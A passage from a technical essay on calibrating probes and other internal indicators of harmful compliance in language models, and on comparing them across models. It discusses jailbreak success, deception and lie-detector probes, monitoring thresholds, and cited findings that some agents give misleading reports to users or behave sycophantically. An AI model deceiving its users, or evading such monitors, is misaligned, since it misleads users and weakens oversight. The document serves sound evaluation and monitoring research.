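which heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. Changing a stretches or compresses the scores, and changing b shifts them all by the same amount. With a = 0.5 and b = −4, for example, the score of 5 that plain logistic regression converts into 99.3% becomes 18%.

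*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularised a simpler version, temperature scaling, which has no b. It works well for many image and text classifiers, but it always maps a score of zero to 50%, so it can't correct scores that are all too high. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme case. On one set of science questions, Gemma3-1B's stated confidence was off by 0.687 on average. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030.

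Isotonic regression doesn't assume a logistic curve. It finds the function g that minimises

Σ (g(s_i) − y_i)², subject to g(s) ≤ g(t) whenever s < t.

Isotonic regression fits a step function, and the height of each step is the compliance rate among the requests on it. *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks* (2018) notes that this flexibility can lead to overfitting on small samples. Requests on the same step also get the same probability, which leaves them tied. In the tests of stated confidence just mentioned, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one, whereas Platt scaling kept them all. An auditor who wants to rank individual requests therefore has a reason to prefer Platt scaling, unless there are plenty of data and the logistic curve clearly fits badly.

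Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression can fit a probability of harmful compliance that rises and then falls as the harmfulness score increases, which is the pattern expected on mixed requests. If compliance only falls as the score increases, Platt scaling can fit it with a negative slope *a*. Isotonic regression can't slope downwards, so it would return a nearly flat line at the base rate.

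### What calibration adds to the compliance rate

Take an invented model A that receives 1,000 harmful requests, sorted into three bins by score:

| Score | Requests | Compliance rate | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Middle | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| High | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

The simplest calibration map gives each request the compliance rate of its bin. The mean calibrated probability is then

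0.4 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 20%,

which is the base rate. It has to be, because each bin's probability is its number of harmful responses divided by its number of requests. Multiplying by the number of requests and adding up the bins gives the 200 harmful responses again. The same argument covers isotonic regression, whose steps are bins chosen by the algorithm. For Platt scaling, the derivative of the loss with respect to b is Σ (p_i − y_i). At the minimum this is zero, so the predicted probabilities and the labels have the same mean.

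Two common variations make the match approximate. A penalty on the size of b pulls the mean away from the base rate. Platt's original method, which *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) describes, also replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values,

(N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) and 1 / (N₋ + 2),

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. For model A the mean would still be 20.0%. For a model that complied with 5 of 100 requests, it would be 5.3%.

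If each model's calibration map is fitted to its own test results, a chart of mean calibrated probabilities just shows the measured compliance rates. The internal indicator doesn't affect these averages, which would be the same if random numbers replaced its scores. In medicine, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) similarly point out in *Calibration* that a risk model's average prediction matches the event rate in the data used to develop it, so comparing the two is informative only on new data.

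The indicator does add information about individual requests. A request in model A's high bin is ten times as likely to get a harmful response as one in the low bin, and the three bins have an AUROC of 0.76. It can also give a forecast for requests that the model has not yet answered. Suppose a new set of 1,000 harmful requests has 100 in the low bin, 300 in the middle and 600 at the top. Without generating or judging a single response, we can estimate the compliance rate as

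0.1 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.6 × 50% = 36.5%.

Even if nothing else has changed, sampling error in the three rates gives this figure a 95% interval of about 32% to 41%. The 50% for the high bin comes from only 200 requests.

The larger risk is that P(Y | S), the compliance rate at a given score, differs between the two sets. The forecast allows the mix of scores to differ, but it assumes that this rate is the same in both. If the new requests use a more effective jailbreak and the high bin's true rate is 70%, the overall rate is 48.5%. The error would not show in the scores, because the number of requests in each bin would be the same as before. Detecting it requires judging at least a sample of the new responses. The assumption of an equal rate can easily fail, as it did when Luo and colleagues applied a calibrated harmfulness score to new kinds of text.

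### Checking the map on held-out requests

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label,

(1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²,

so lower is better. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between prediction and outcome, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) · |ȳ_k − p̄_k|,

where n_k is the number of requests in bin k, ȳ_k their compliance rate and p̄_k their mean predicted probability.

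Model A shows why ECE alone isn't enough. If the held-out rates match the table, the three-bin map has an ECE of zero, but so does a map that gives every request 20%. The three-bin map has the better Brier score, 0.133 compared with 0.160, because the Brier score also depends on how well a map separates higher-risk requests from lower-risk ones. In the scenario with the better jailbreak, the three-bin map's ECE would be 0.12, because its predictions would be 20 points too low for 60% of the requests.

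Calibration can lower a signal's Brier score without making the signal better at ranking. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies Platt scaling to the forecasts of several language models. For the four that had not been trained for the task, the Brier score fell by 0.077 to 0.102. AUROC changed by at most 0.003 for any model.

The recalibration slope tests whether the predictions are too spread out. The analyst fits

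logit P(Y_i = 1) = α + β · logit(p_i)

to the held-out data. A slope β of 1 is ideal. Below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low, and above 1 they are too timid. To find out whether predictions are too high or too low on average, the analyst fixes β at 1 and estimates α alone, as *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* explains. A negative α then means that the map overestimates compliance. On the data used for fitting, an unpenalised Platt map always has α = 0 and β = 1, so both numbers are informative only on held-out requests.

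Luo and colleagues' harmfulness score had a slope of 0.545 on its original data, so it was far too confident. Platt scaling, fitted to a separate slice of data, brought the slope to 1.019 and reduced ECE from 0.045 to 0.009. Probabilities can still be inaccurate when the slope is close to 1. On WildJailbreak, the same map had a slope of 0.994 but an ECE of 0.146.

These checks need a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve, and they recommend checking only the intercept and slope in smaller samples. The suggestion comes from medicine, but the problem is no easier for language models. The four models in the Fujitsu study each gave between 42 and 174 unsafe responses, which is below the minimum even before any split into calibration and test sets.

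The shortage of positive cases is worst for the safest models. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models on 477 everyday computer tasks, such as returning a purchase, and used a language model as judge to find misleading reports to the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most, with 114 in 459 judged runs, and Claude Opus 5 had none in 472. With no positive cases, developers can't fit a calibration curve for Claude Opus 5. The data support only an upper limit of about 0.6% (at 95% confidence) on its rate of misleading reports in such tasks, and that limit comes from the behavioural test alone. If harmful compliance becomes equally rare, developers will need much larger or harder sets of requests to calibrate an indicator at all.

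### Fixing the false-positive rate instead

One way around the shortage is to calibrate on harmless inputs only. The analyst picks a false-positive rate f, such as 1%, and sets each model's threshold at the score that a fraction f of harmless inputs exceed:

τ_m = the (1 − f) quantile of S_m on harmless inputs.

This method requires no harmful requests or judged responses, and it removes differences in units between models, as a calibration map does. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) sets thresholds this way for three kinds of lie detector on each of 31 models.

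Thresholds with the same f flag the same share of harmless inputs in every model, but the share of harmful responses they catch can differ. The compliance rate among harmful requests above the threshold can differ too, and might be 50% in one model and 5% in another. The false alarm rate also varies with the kind of harmless input. Cooney and colleagues used Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and a threshold that flags 1% of these could flag a much larger share of prompts that are harmless but sound alarming.

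A 1% false positive rate can also leave most alarms false when harmful compliance is rare. If 10 in every 10,000 requests lead to harmful compliance and the indicator catches seven of them, it will also flag about 100 of the other 9,990 requests, so only about 7% of its alarms will be correct.

Low false-positive rates are hard to set accurately because they depend on a few extreme scores. With 500 harmless prompts, the five highest scores determine a 1% threshold. Luo and colleagues give a general bound on the sampling error of

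√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

which holds with probability 1 − δ for n calibration prompts. For 500 prompts and δ = 0.05 this is 6 percentage points. The bound covers all thresholds at once and is therefore pessimistic for any single one, but even the ordinary standard error is 0.44 points, almost half of the 1% target. A change in the prompts can matter more. When Luo and colleagues set their harmfulness filter to a nominal 1% and applied it to the JailbreakBench requests, the threshold was above every score and the filter blocked nothing.

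A high AUROC guarantees little about detection at a particular threshold, because detection can rise steeply over a small range of thresholds. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect false claims in agents' reports and tested it on Gemini models' runs, 37 of which contained such claims. Its AUROC was 0.979. It caught 7 of the 37 at a false-positive rate of 1%, 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. The false-positive rates are per turn of a conversation, while detection is per run, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would mean a false alarm in about 15% of runs. The probe used the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts, so this isn't a case of anchoring.

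A mistake in setting the threshold affected one of the best-known results on deception probes. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they found that the released code did not match the described method. In the described method, a response's score is the mean of its token scores, and the threshold is the value that 1% of harmless responses exceed. The code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all harmless responses. After the correction, detection on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

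The correction changed neither the probe nor its ranking of the responses. Since it lowered detection, the new threshold must be higher, so the old one had flagged more than 1% of the harmless responses. Length may be part of the explanation, because a short response with a high average adds only a few tokens to the pool but counts as a full response in the corrected calculation. Cooney and colleagues say they would not have expected the difference to matter much. However, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that their thresholds were unstable and that a change of layer could greatly alter the share of deception caught. Differences of this kind could easily affect a comparison of detection rates between two models.

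### A good signal behind a bad threshold

A badly placed threshold can also make a useful signal look worthless. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

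Most of this information was also in the model's output scores. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the model's score for "NO" as the next token from its score for "YES", and this margin had an AUROC of 0.887. But "YES" scored higher than "NO" for all 1,200 conclusions, and the mean margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the boundary from zero to about 2.93 raised accuracy to 81.0%. The researchers fitted the boundary on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Platt scaling, which also fits a slope, did no better because accuracy depends only on where the boundary lies.

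Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The mean margin moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt wording, accuracy was lower the further the mean margin was from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the margin's AUROC varied much less. An evaluator who compared only the models' answers would have mistaken some of these differences in offset for differences in ability.

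The task was logic, where the correct answers are known exactly. Anchoring uses the model's own behaviour as the label, which would have failed in this experiment because the model gave the same answer every time. Villuri and colleagues could find the right boundary only because they had labels from outside the model, or knew that half of the conclusions were valid. Placing the boundary at the median margin also gave 81.0%.

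Moving the boundary did not fix every failure. When the answers were the arbitrary letters "A" and "B", a 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, so its ranking was almost perfectly backwards, and shifting the boundary left accuracy at about 50%. The fitted boundary also transferred only partly to other wordings of the question. Accuracy was 77% to 83% where the offsets were similar, but 63% to 75% where they differed by two standard deviations. The ranking transferred better than the offset, so Villuri and colleagues re-estimate the offset for each prompt format. An anchored indicator could therefore need a new calibration map even when only the system prompt changes.

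## What can be compared once each model is calibrated

An auditor who has fitted a calibration map for every model can compare the models in three ways. Predictive strength is the AUROC of a model's indicator for that model's own behaviour. Calibrated risk is the mean probability of harmful compliance over a common set Q of n requests, which every model has answered:

R_m(Q) = (1/n) Σ g_m(S_m(x)), summed over the requests x in Q.

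Forecast risk is the same average over requests the models have not yet answered. All three come from the same scores and labels, so readers can easily mistake a change in one for a change in another.

| Quantity | Meaning of a rise from one model to the next |
|---|---|
| Predictive strength | The indicator ranks the requests that the new model fulfils above the others more reliably |
| Calibrated risk, common requests | The judge counts more of the new model's responses as harmful compliance |
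| Forecast risk, same new requests | The new model will comply more often, provided its map holds for these requests |

If the auditor fits each map to Q itself, calibrated risk is just the measured compliance rate, but the auditor can still compare the models request by request. Two models with a calibrated risk of 20% may be vulnerable to different requests, and comparing g_A(S_A(x)) with g_B(S_B(x)) for the same request x would show this.

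### Equal AUROC, unequal compliance

Predictive strength is not a measure of safety. Take two invented models, B and C, that each receive the same 1,000 harmful requests. In both models, 7% of the requests that the model fulfils have low scores, 20% have middle scores and 73% have high scores. Of the requests it refuses, 77% score low, 20% middle and 3% high. A random fulfilled request lands in a higher bin than a random refused one with probability

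0.73 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.862,

and in the same bin with probability 0.116. Counting ties as half, both models have an AUROC of 0.92. But B fulfils 100 of the requests and C fulfils 400.

| Score | B: fulfilled | B: rate | C: fulfilled | C: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 of 700 | 1% | 28 of 490 | 6% |
| Middle | 20 of 200 | 10% | 80 of 200 | 40% |
| High | 73 of 100 | 73% | 292 of 310 | 94% |
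| All | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |

Bayes' rule explains how this can happen. The odds of compliance at a score s are

P(Y = 1 | s) / P(Y = 0 | s) = [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)] × [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)].

AUROC depends only on the second factor, which is how the scores are distributed among fulfilled requests and among refused ones. The first factor, the base odds of compliance, is 1/9 in B and 2/3 in C, so the odds of compliance in every bin are six times as high in C as in B.

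A model can become safer while its AUROC falls. Suppose the developer of B trains it to refuse 60 of the 73 high-scoring requests it used to fulfil, and the scores don't change. Compliance drops from 10% to 4%. Most of the 40 requests it still fulfils have low or middle scores, where the indicator was already weakest, so the AUROC drops from 0.92 to 0.78.

AUROC is undefined for a model that never complies, because there are no fulfilled requests to compare with the refused ones, and it is imprecise for a model that rarely complies. With the score distributions above, the standard error is about 0.016 for B, which complied 100 times, but would be about 0.07 for a model that complied five times. A chart of predictive strength would therefore be noisiest for very safe models and would leave out any that refused everything.

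### Changing the requests

AUROC also depends on which requests are in the test. Model A, from the earlier calibration example, had an AUROC of 0.76 on 1,000 harmful requests. If we add 1,000 harmless requests that all score low, the low bin has 1,380 negative cases instead of 380, because none of the new requests can lead to harmful compliance. The AUROC rises to 0.87, the calibrated risk falls from 20% to 10%, and the compliance rate in the low bin falls from 5% to 1.4%. Model A's scores and answers on the original requests are unchanged. Harmless requests raised Mistral's AUROC in the Fujitsu study in the same way.

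Forecast risk also depends on the requests. If 1,000 new harmful requests had 400 low, 300 middle and 300 high scores in model B, its map would forecast a compliance rate of 25.3%, compared with 10% on the original set. The rise would come entirely from the change in requests. A developer who compared the 10% for B with a forecast for its successor on the new set couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the model, so both models need forecasts on the same requests.

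More testing removes only some of the uncertainty in a forecast. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which focuses on rare failures, tries to identify which gaps in the evidence more data would close. For model B, judging more responses to the original kind of request would reduce the error in each bin's rate, but would not show that the rates hold for a new kind of jailbreak.

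### Larger models are easier to read

Predictive strength can rise from one model to the next even when the inputs and the behaviour stay the same, because larger models represent many distinctions more clearly. The best evidence comes from Wu and Wei, who measured how probe error, E = 1 − AUROC, depends on model size and the number of labelled training examples.

On 14 public safety datasets, a classifier given only which words occurred reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00, so a probe could often do little better. To get harder tests, Wu and Wei first built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. One pair in the truth dataset states that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true) or in the Marine Corps (false). In the general harm dataset, a request about printing passable twenty-pound notes at home is paired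 with one about printing stage money.

They trained probes on 20 base models, which are models before any chat or safety training, from five families and with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe had between 32 and one million training labels and was tested on 36,000 other examples. With a million labels, the error followed a power law,

E(N) = A·N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters in billions and A is the error at one billion. On the truth task, the error of the probe that reads all layers fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. The fitted values were A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, so doubling the size of the model multiplied the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86. The other tasks had slopes of their own:

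| Task | Difference between the paired texts | Error after doubling Qwen2.5's size |
|---|---|---|
| General harm | A harmful request or a harmless twin | × 0.75 |
| Sycophancy | A false or true claim by the user, with which the assistant agrees | × 0.75 |
| Truth | A false or true statement | × 0.86 |
| Jailbreak | A harmful or harmless request in the same wrapper | × 0.87 |
| Prompt injection | A harmful or harmless request hidden in the same document or tool output | × 0.88 |
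| Policy violation | A rule that the content breaks or one that it does not | × 0.89 |

The slope also differed between families. On the truth task, doubling model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma 4, 0.86 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in OLMo 3 and 0.93 in Ministral 3. The direction is well supported, because error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and family and for both kinds of probe. The exact slopes are less certain. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and in one pair the larger model did worse. The estimates settled only when the largest model in the fit had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest, but the OLMo and Ministral models span less than a factor of five.

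A second law describes the effect of the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · K / (K + D√N).

The error starts at 0.5, the rate expected from guessing, and falls towards the floor E(N) as the number of labels grows. The constant K depends on the model family and the task, and is about 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on the truth task. Because D is multiplied by √N, larger models approach their floor with fewer labels. The smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from 0.5 to its floor, and the largest needed 240. The simpler probe, which reads one token at one layer, improves more gradually, and its formula needs one more constant.

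This matters when comparing models with few labels. To reach an AUROC of 0.85 on truth, the all-layer probe needed 200,000 labels on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 16,000 on the 7-billion one and 790 on the 72-billion one. Outcome labels are much scarcer, and the Fujitsu study had only 1,000 per model. With so few labels, a larger model may have a higher AUROC partly because its probe is closer to its lowest achievable error.

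When fitted to the smaller models of a family, the laws predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. Neighbouring models are often similar, so Wu and Wei also compared the size law with the assumption that the next model would have the same error as the last. The size law came within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the assumption.

However, the labels in all six datasets describe the text, not what the model would do. Every example in the jailbreak and prompt injection datasets ends with the same refusal, "I can't help with that.", whatever the model under study would have answered. The improvement with size is therefore in how readable a distinction is in the activations. Wu and Wei describe it this way and contrast it with earlier studies of how behaviour changes with scale, some of which found that larger models were more sycophantic.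 Sycophancy could thus become easier to detect while also becoming more common.

Later training affects readability as well. On the truth task, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 had 0.60 to 0.87 times the probe error of the corresponding base models. Two newer chat models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, had errors about 0.005 above the base models' trend line, so the gain is not universal.

Wu and Wei did not test outcome probes, so the same laws may not hold for them. But outcome probes probably also score higher when harm is easier to read from the model, because part of their AUROC on mixed sets comes from recognising harmless requests. If a developer's outcome probe improved from 0.85 to 0.93 between two generations of a model, greater readability could explain the whole improvement. The same caution applies to lie detectors, such as those Cooney and colleagues compared across 31 models.

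### A lesson from clinical trials

Medical statisticians have a name for the step from predicting individual cases to predicting the effect of a change. Trials that wait for deaths can take many years, so researchers look for a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement that can replace the final outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, required that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. The central condition is, in simplified form,

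P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction. A measurement can meet this condition for some treatments and fail for others. Blood pressure, Prentice suggests, might stand in for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

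If we replace the patient's outcome with harmful compliance and the treatment with the model, the condition becomes

P(Y = 1 | S, m) = P(Y = 1 | S),

which means that all models share one calibration map. B and C violate it. Even if their bins had the same boundaries, applying B's map to C's scores would give a risk of 25%, when C in fact complies with 40% of the requests. Anchoring avoids the error by giving each model its own map. But the correction from 25% to 40% comes entirely from C's behavioural labels. The indicator supplied only the 25%.

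Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, split the problem into two levels. At the individual level, they ask whether patients with a better surrogate value also have a better outcome, after allowing for treatment. At the trial level, they ask whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Each level has an R², the share of variation the surrogate explains.

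In advanced ovarian cancer, the time until the disease progressed was a good surrogate for survival, with an R² of about 0.89 at the individual level and 0.95 at the trial level. In macular degeneration, an eye disease, the change in vision after six months was tested as a surrogate for the change after a year, and the corresponding values of 0.48 and 0.69 were judged too low. These analyses often compared individual treatment centres instead of whole trials, to have enough comparisons. A single trial or centre gives one effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome, and that pair can't show whether the relationship holds elsewhere.

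A measure that works at the individual level may not work at the trial level. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) discuss breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery, some of whom have a pathological complete response, meaning that no invasive tumour remains at surgery. In data from 12 trials with 11,955 patients, these patients had a hazard of relapse, death or similar events 0.44 times that of the others. Yet across the trials, a treatment's effect on the response rate explained about 3% of the variation in its effect on this outcome. By contrast, in trials of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, disease-free survival worked at both levels, with a trial-level R² of 0.85.

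Such a gap can arise in several ways. A treatment may affect survival without acting through the surrogate, for example by being toxic. Milder disease may improve both the surrogate and survival, so that the two are correlated among patients even if changing one does nothing to the other. Doctors may also treat patients more aggressively after a poor surrogate result, which evens out the final outcomes. For these reasons, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial designers, calls for evidence at both levels.

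A more accurate predictor does not solve the problem. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) considers AI models that predict heart failure. Even an accurate model can give a wrong estimate of a drug's effect if the drug changes the risk of heart failure through a mechanism that the model does not capture.

### Evidence within a model and across models

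For language models, a request corresponds to a patient, and a change to the model, such as a round of safety training, corresponds to a treatment. The Fujitsu outcome probe's success on Llama is individual-level evidence, because it concerns differences between requests to one model. Repeating the study on Gemma, Mistral and Qwen gives more evidence of the same kind. Trial-level evidence would show that when a change to a model lowers the indicator, harmful compliance falls by a predictable amount. Showing this would require data from many such changes.

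The medical explanations for a gap have plausible counterparts in models. Training might change the model's answers through features that the probe doesn't measure. Some jailbreak wrappers may succeed often and leave a recognisable trace, so a probe could predict success by detecting the wrapper. A developer might also train the model further on requests with high scores, and so change the relationship between score and behaviour.

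Anchoring makes the trial-level test easy to pass by accident, because the map always reproduces the measured compliance rate if the auditor refits it after every change. The test is only meaningful if the auditor commits to a prediction before seeing the new labels.

One option is to apply the old version's map to the new version's scores. This works only if the scores keep the same scale, and Tsatsos's results after distillation show that they may not. The other option is to calibrate each version on one set of requests, forecast its compliance on a second set, and check the forecast by judging the responses to the second set. Even a random indicator could appear to forecast well, because a model that complies often on one set probably complies often on another. The indicator adds information only if its forecasts are more accurate than assuming that each version's compliance rate stays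 the same as on the first set.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out the trial-level problem for products built on language models. The surrogate is an offline test score and the true outcome is a measure of user behaviour, but the reasoning also applies to internal indicators. Schultzberg proves that a score can satisfy Prentice's condition within every product change and still be useless for predicting which changes will help, and that it can predict the effects of changes perfectly even when the condition fails.

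Measurement noise makes a real trial-level relationship look weaker. If R² is the true value, the value calculated from noisy estimates tends towards

κ_S · κ_Y · R²,

where κ_S is the share of the variation in the estimated surrogate effects that is real, and κ_Y is the same share for the outcome. In Schultzberg's example, shares of 0.8 and 0.5 turn a true R² of 0.6 into an apparent 0.24. Analysts can correct for this if they know the sampling error of each estimate, by subtracting the error variances before computing the correlation. The example assumes 200 past changes, though, and few developers of open models have published anything like 200 comparable versions.

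The relationship between two effects can be weak even when both are measured precisely. Schultzberg also examined 183 past experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive and found this pattern. A decision rule based on the weak relationship sent every change to a live test.

Relationships at the trial level can also weaken over time. When patients with advanced colorectal cancer had few options after their first treatment failed, time to progression was an excellent surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues give this as an example of how better follow-up treatments can weaken a surrogate. An indicator validated on past rounds of refusal training may similarly fail when developers use a new method to make models safe.

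### Conditions for a fair trend

A chart showing whether models are becoming safer should plot calibrated risk on one fixed set of requests, with AUROC reported separately to measure the indicator's quality. Every model should be tested with the same requests, sampling settings and judge, but in its own normal chat format. Old models have to be retested with the current procedure, since their published figures probably come from a different one. These steps address what Chouldechova and colleagues call apples-to-oranges comparisons, but not their other concern, measurements of low validity. A judge that is wrong equally often for every model only shrinks the measured differences between them, but Schultzberg shows that if the judge's accuracy differs between models, the apparent change can have the wrong sign.

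The probe should also be built the same way for every model. On Qwen2.5-32B, Wu and Wei found that the simpler probe was better with fewer than about 9,100 labels and the all-layer probe was better with more, so switching between them could cause a jump in the trend. Either every model should have enough labels for the error to level off, or the number of labels should be varied so that readers can see the learning curve. Each map should then be checked on held-out requests from the same model. If the old model's map is well calibrated and the new model's is overconfident, their forecasts are not comparable.

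Using the same requests for every model makes real differences between models easier to detect. Suppose an old model fulfils 100 of 1,000 requests and its successor fulfils 80. If the results are treated as independent samples, the difference of 2 percentage points has a standard error of 1.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. But if both models fulfil 70 of the same requests, only the old one fulfils another 30, and only the new one fulfils another 10, the standard error of the paired difference is 0.6 points, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

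Comparing two calibrated models still isn't enough to establish a trend. A single step between models can mislead, as the unstable slopes from neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes show. A series that mixes model families may reflect differences between developers more than progress over time. Claiming that the indicator itself tracks safety requires the stronger evidence described above, in which the auditor fixes forecasts in advance and tests them over many changes to models.

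The behavioural tests also have to continue. Schultzberg points out that once a team acts on a surrogate alone, it stops collecting the outcomes needed to detect a change in how the surrogate relates to them. The remedy is to keep measuring outcomes for a random sample of cases. For an internal indicator, this means judging a random sample of each new model's responses, including responses to requests with low scores.

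## Studies that set internal signals beside behaviour in many models

To learn whether an internal indicator tracks safety across models, researchers have to measure both the indicator and the behaviour in many models. The few existing studies cover between two and about twenty open models, mostly with fewer than ten billion parameters. Some train a probe on a model's own outputs, which is the first half of anchoring. Others build the signal without using any outputs and then compute its correlation with behaviour across models. This correlation can show whether the signal deserves any trust, but it doesn't turn one model's score into a probability.

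### Toxic prompts and toxic continuations

In *Aligned Probing*, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues (2025) studied toxicity, defined as language likely to make people leave a discussion. They took 22,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset and had each model continue every prompt 25 times with random sampling. Perspective API, a widely used scoring service, rated the prompts and continuations from 0 to 1 on general toxicity and on five narrower attributes: profanity, insults, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit language. The behavioural score for a prompt was the highest toxicity among its 25 continuations, so it measures a model's worst response rather than its typical one.

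The researchers also recorded the activations at every layer and averaged them, once over the tokens of the prompt and once over the tokens of the continuation. They then trained linear probes to predict toxicity scores from these averages. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was their measure of how strongly a model encodes toxicity. There were four scenarios:

| Scenario | Activations from | Score to predict | Highest correlation |
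|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | Toxicity of the prompt | 0.83 |
| Forward | Continuation | Toxicity of the prompt | 0.73 |
| Output | Continuation | Toxicity of the continuation | 0.72 |
| Backward | Prompt | Toxicity of the worst continuation | 0.67 |

These figures are averages over the six attributes and six base models from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families.

The Backward scenario comes closest to anchoring. Its probe reads only the prompt's activations, and its labels come from what the same model then writes, as with the outcome probes that Li and colleagues trained on four model families. Its predictions are in the units of the behaviour, but the correlation of 0.67 can't show whether they are calibrated, since it would be the same if every prediction were 0.2 too high. The prompt's toxicity also accounts for part of the result. The worst continuation scored 0.61 on average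 after toxic prompts and 0.25 after the others, so a probe that only recognised toxic prompts would still partly predict the output.

Across the six attributes, stronger encoding went with more toxic output, with correlations of up to 0.81 in the Input scenario and 0.69 in the Backward scenario. Across models, however, stronger encoding of the prompt's toxicity went with less toxic output. When Waldis and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models, the correlation on toxic prompts reached −0.89 in the Forward scenario.

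Both results can be true. Profanity depends on single words, which are easy to detect in a prompt and easy to repeat, so models encode it strongly and also produce toxic continuations. Threats depend more on context, and the models encoded them less strongly and repeated them less. When models are compared on the same attribute, one that represents the prompt's toxicity more clearly may be better able to avoid repeating it. But an auditor who took the sign of the relation from a comparison of attributes and applied it to models would rank the models backwards.

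In the Backward scenario, more toxic models also tended to be more predictable, with a correlation across models of 0.71 on toxic prompts, probably because models that seldom write toxic text give a probe less variation to predict. After toxic prompts, the worst continuations of the instruction-tuned models had an average toxicity of 0.33, compared with 0.62 for the base models, and depended less on how toxic the prompt was.

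The correlations across models are weaker evidence than their size suggests. On toxic prompts, the base models had toxicity scores between 0.58 and 0.63, and the instruction-tuned models between 0.21 and 0.42. With two groups this far apart, almost anything that instruction tuning changes would correlate strongly with toxicity. A correlation of −0.89 therefore doesn't show that the encoding could rank several instruction-tuned models, which is what a developer would need.

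In another experiment, which goes against the general pattern, Waldis and colleagues examined versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Aya-23 that other researchers had detoxified with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. On toxic prompts, the worst-case toxicity score fell from 0.63 to 0.33 in Llama-2, from 0.63 to 0.29 in Llama-3 and from 0.37 to 0.18 in Aya-23. The encoding of toxicity also weakened in all layers and all four scenarios, as did the encoding of simple properties such as the prompt's length. Instruction tuning had also reduced toxicity, but it had strengthened the encoding of the prompt's toxicity, so a forecast based on that relation would have wrongly predicted that the detoxified models would become more toxic.

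Behaviour can also change without a matching change in the strength of encoding. Waldis and colleagues gave six instruction-tuned models the same task in four wordings. The toxicity of Llama-3.1's responses to insulting prompts had a spread of 0.09, while the encoding of the prompts' toxicity varied by only about 0.001 across the models.

To test for causation, they skipped layers 2 to 10 of the base OLMo model, which encode toxicity strongly, one at a time. Worst-case toxicity rose by 2.0 points out of 100 on average, by 6.2 points at layer 7, and by up to 16 points for profanity. They conclude that information about the prompt's toxicity helps a model write less toxic text. That is plausible, but skipping a layer removes everything it computes, so some of the rise may come from general damage. The test also covered only one model, because it needs a lot of computation.

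### High separation with high compliance

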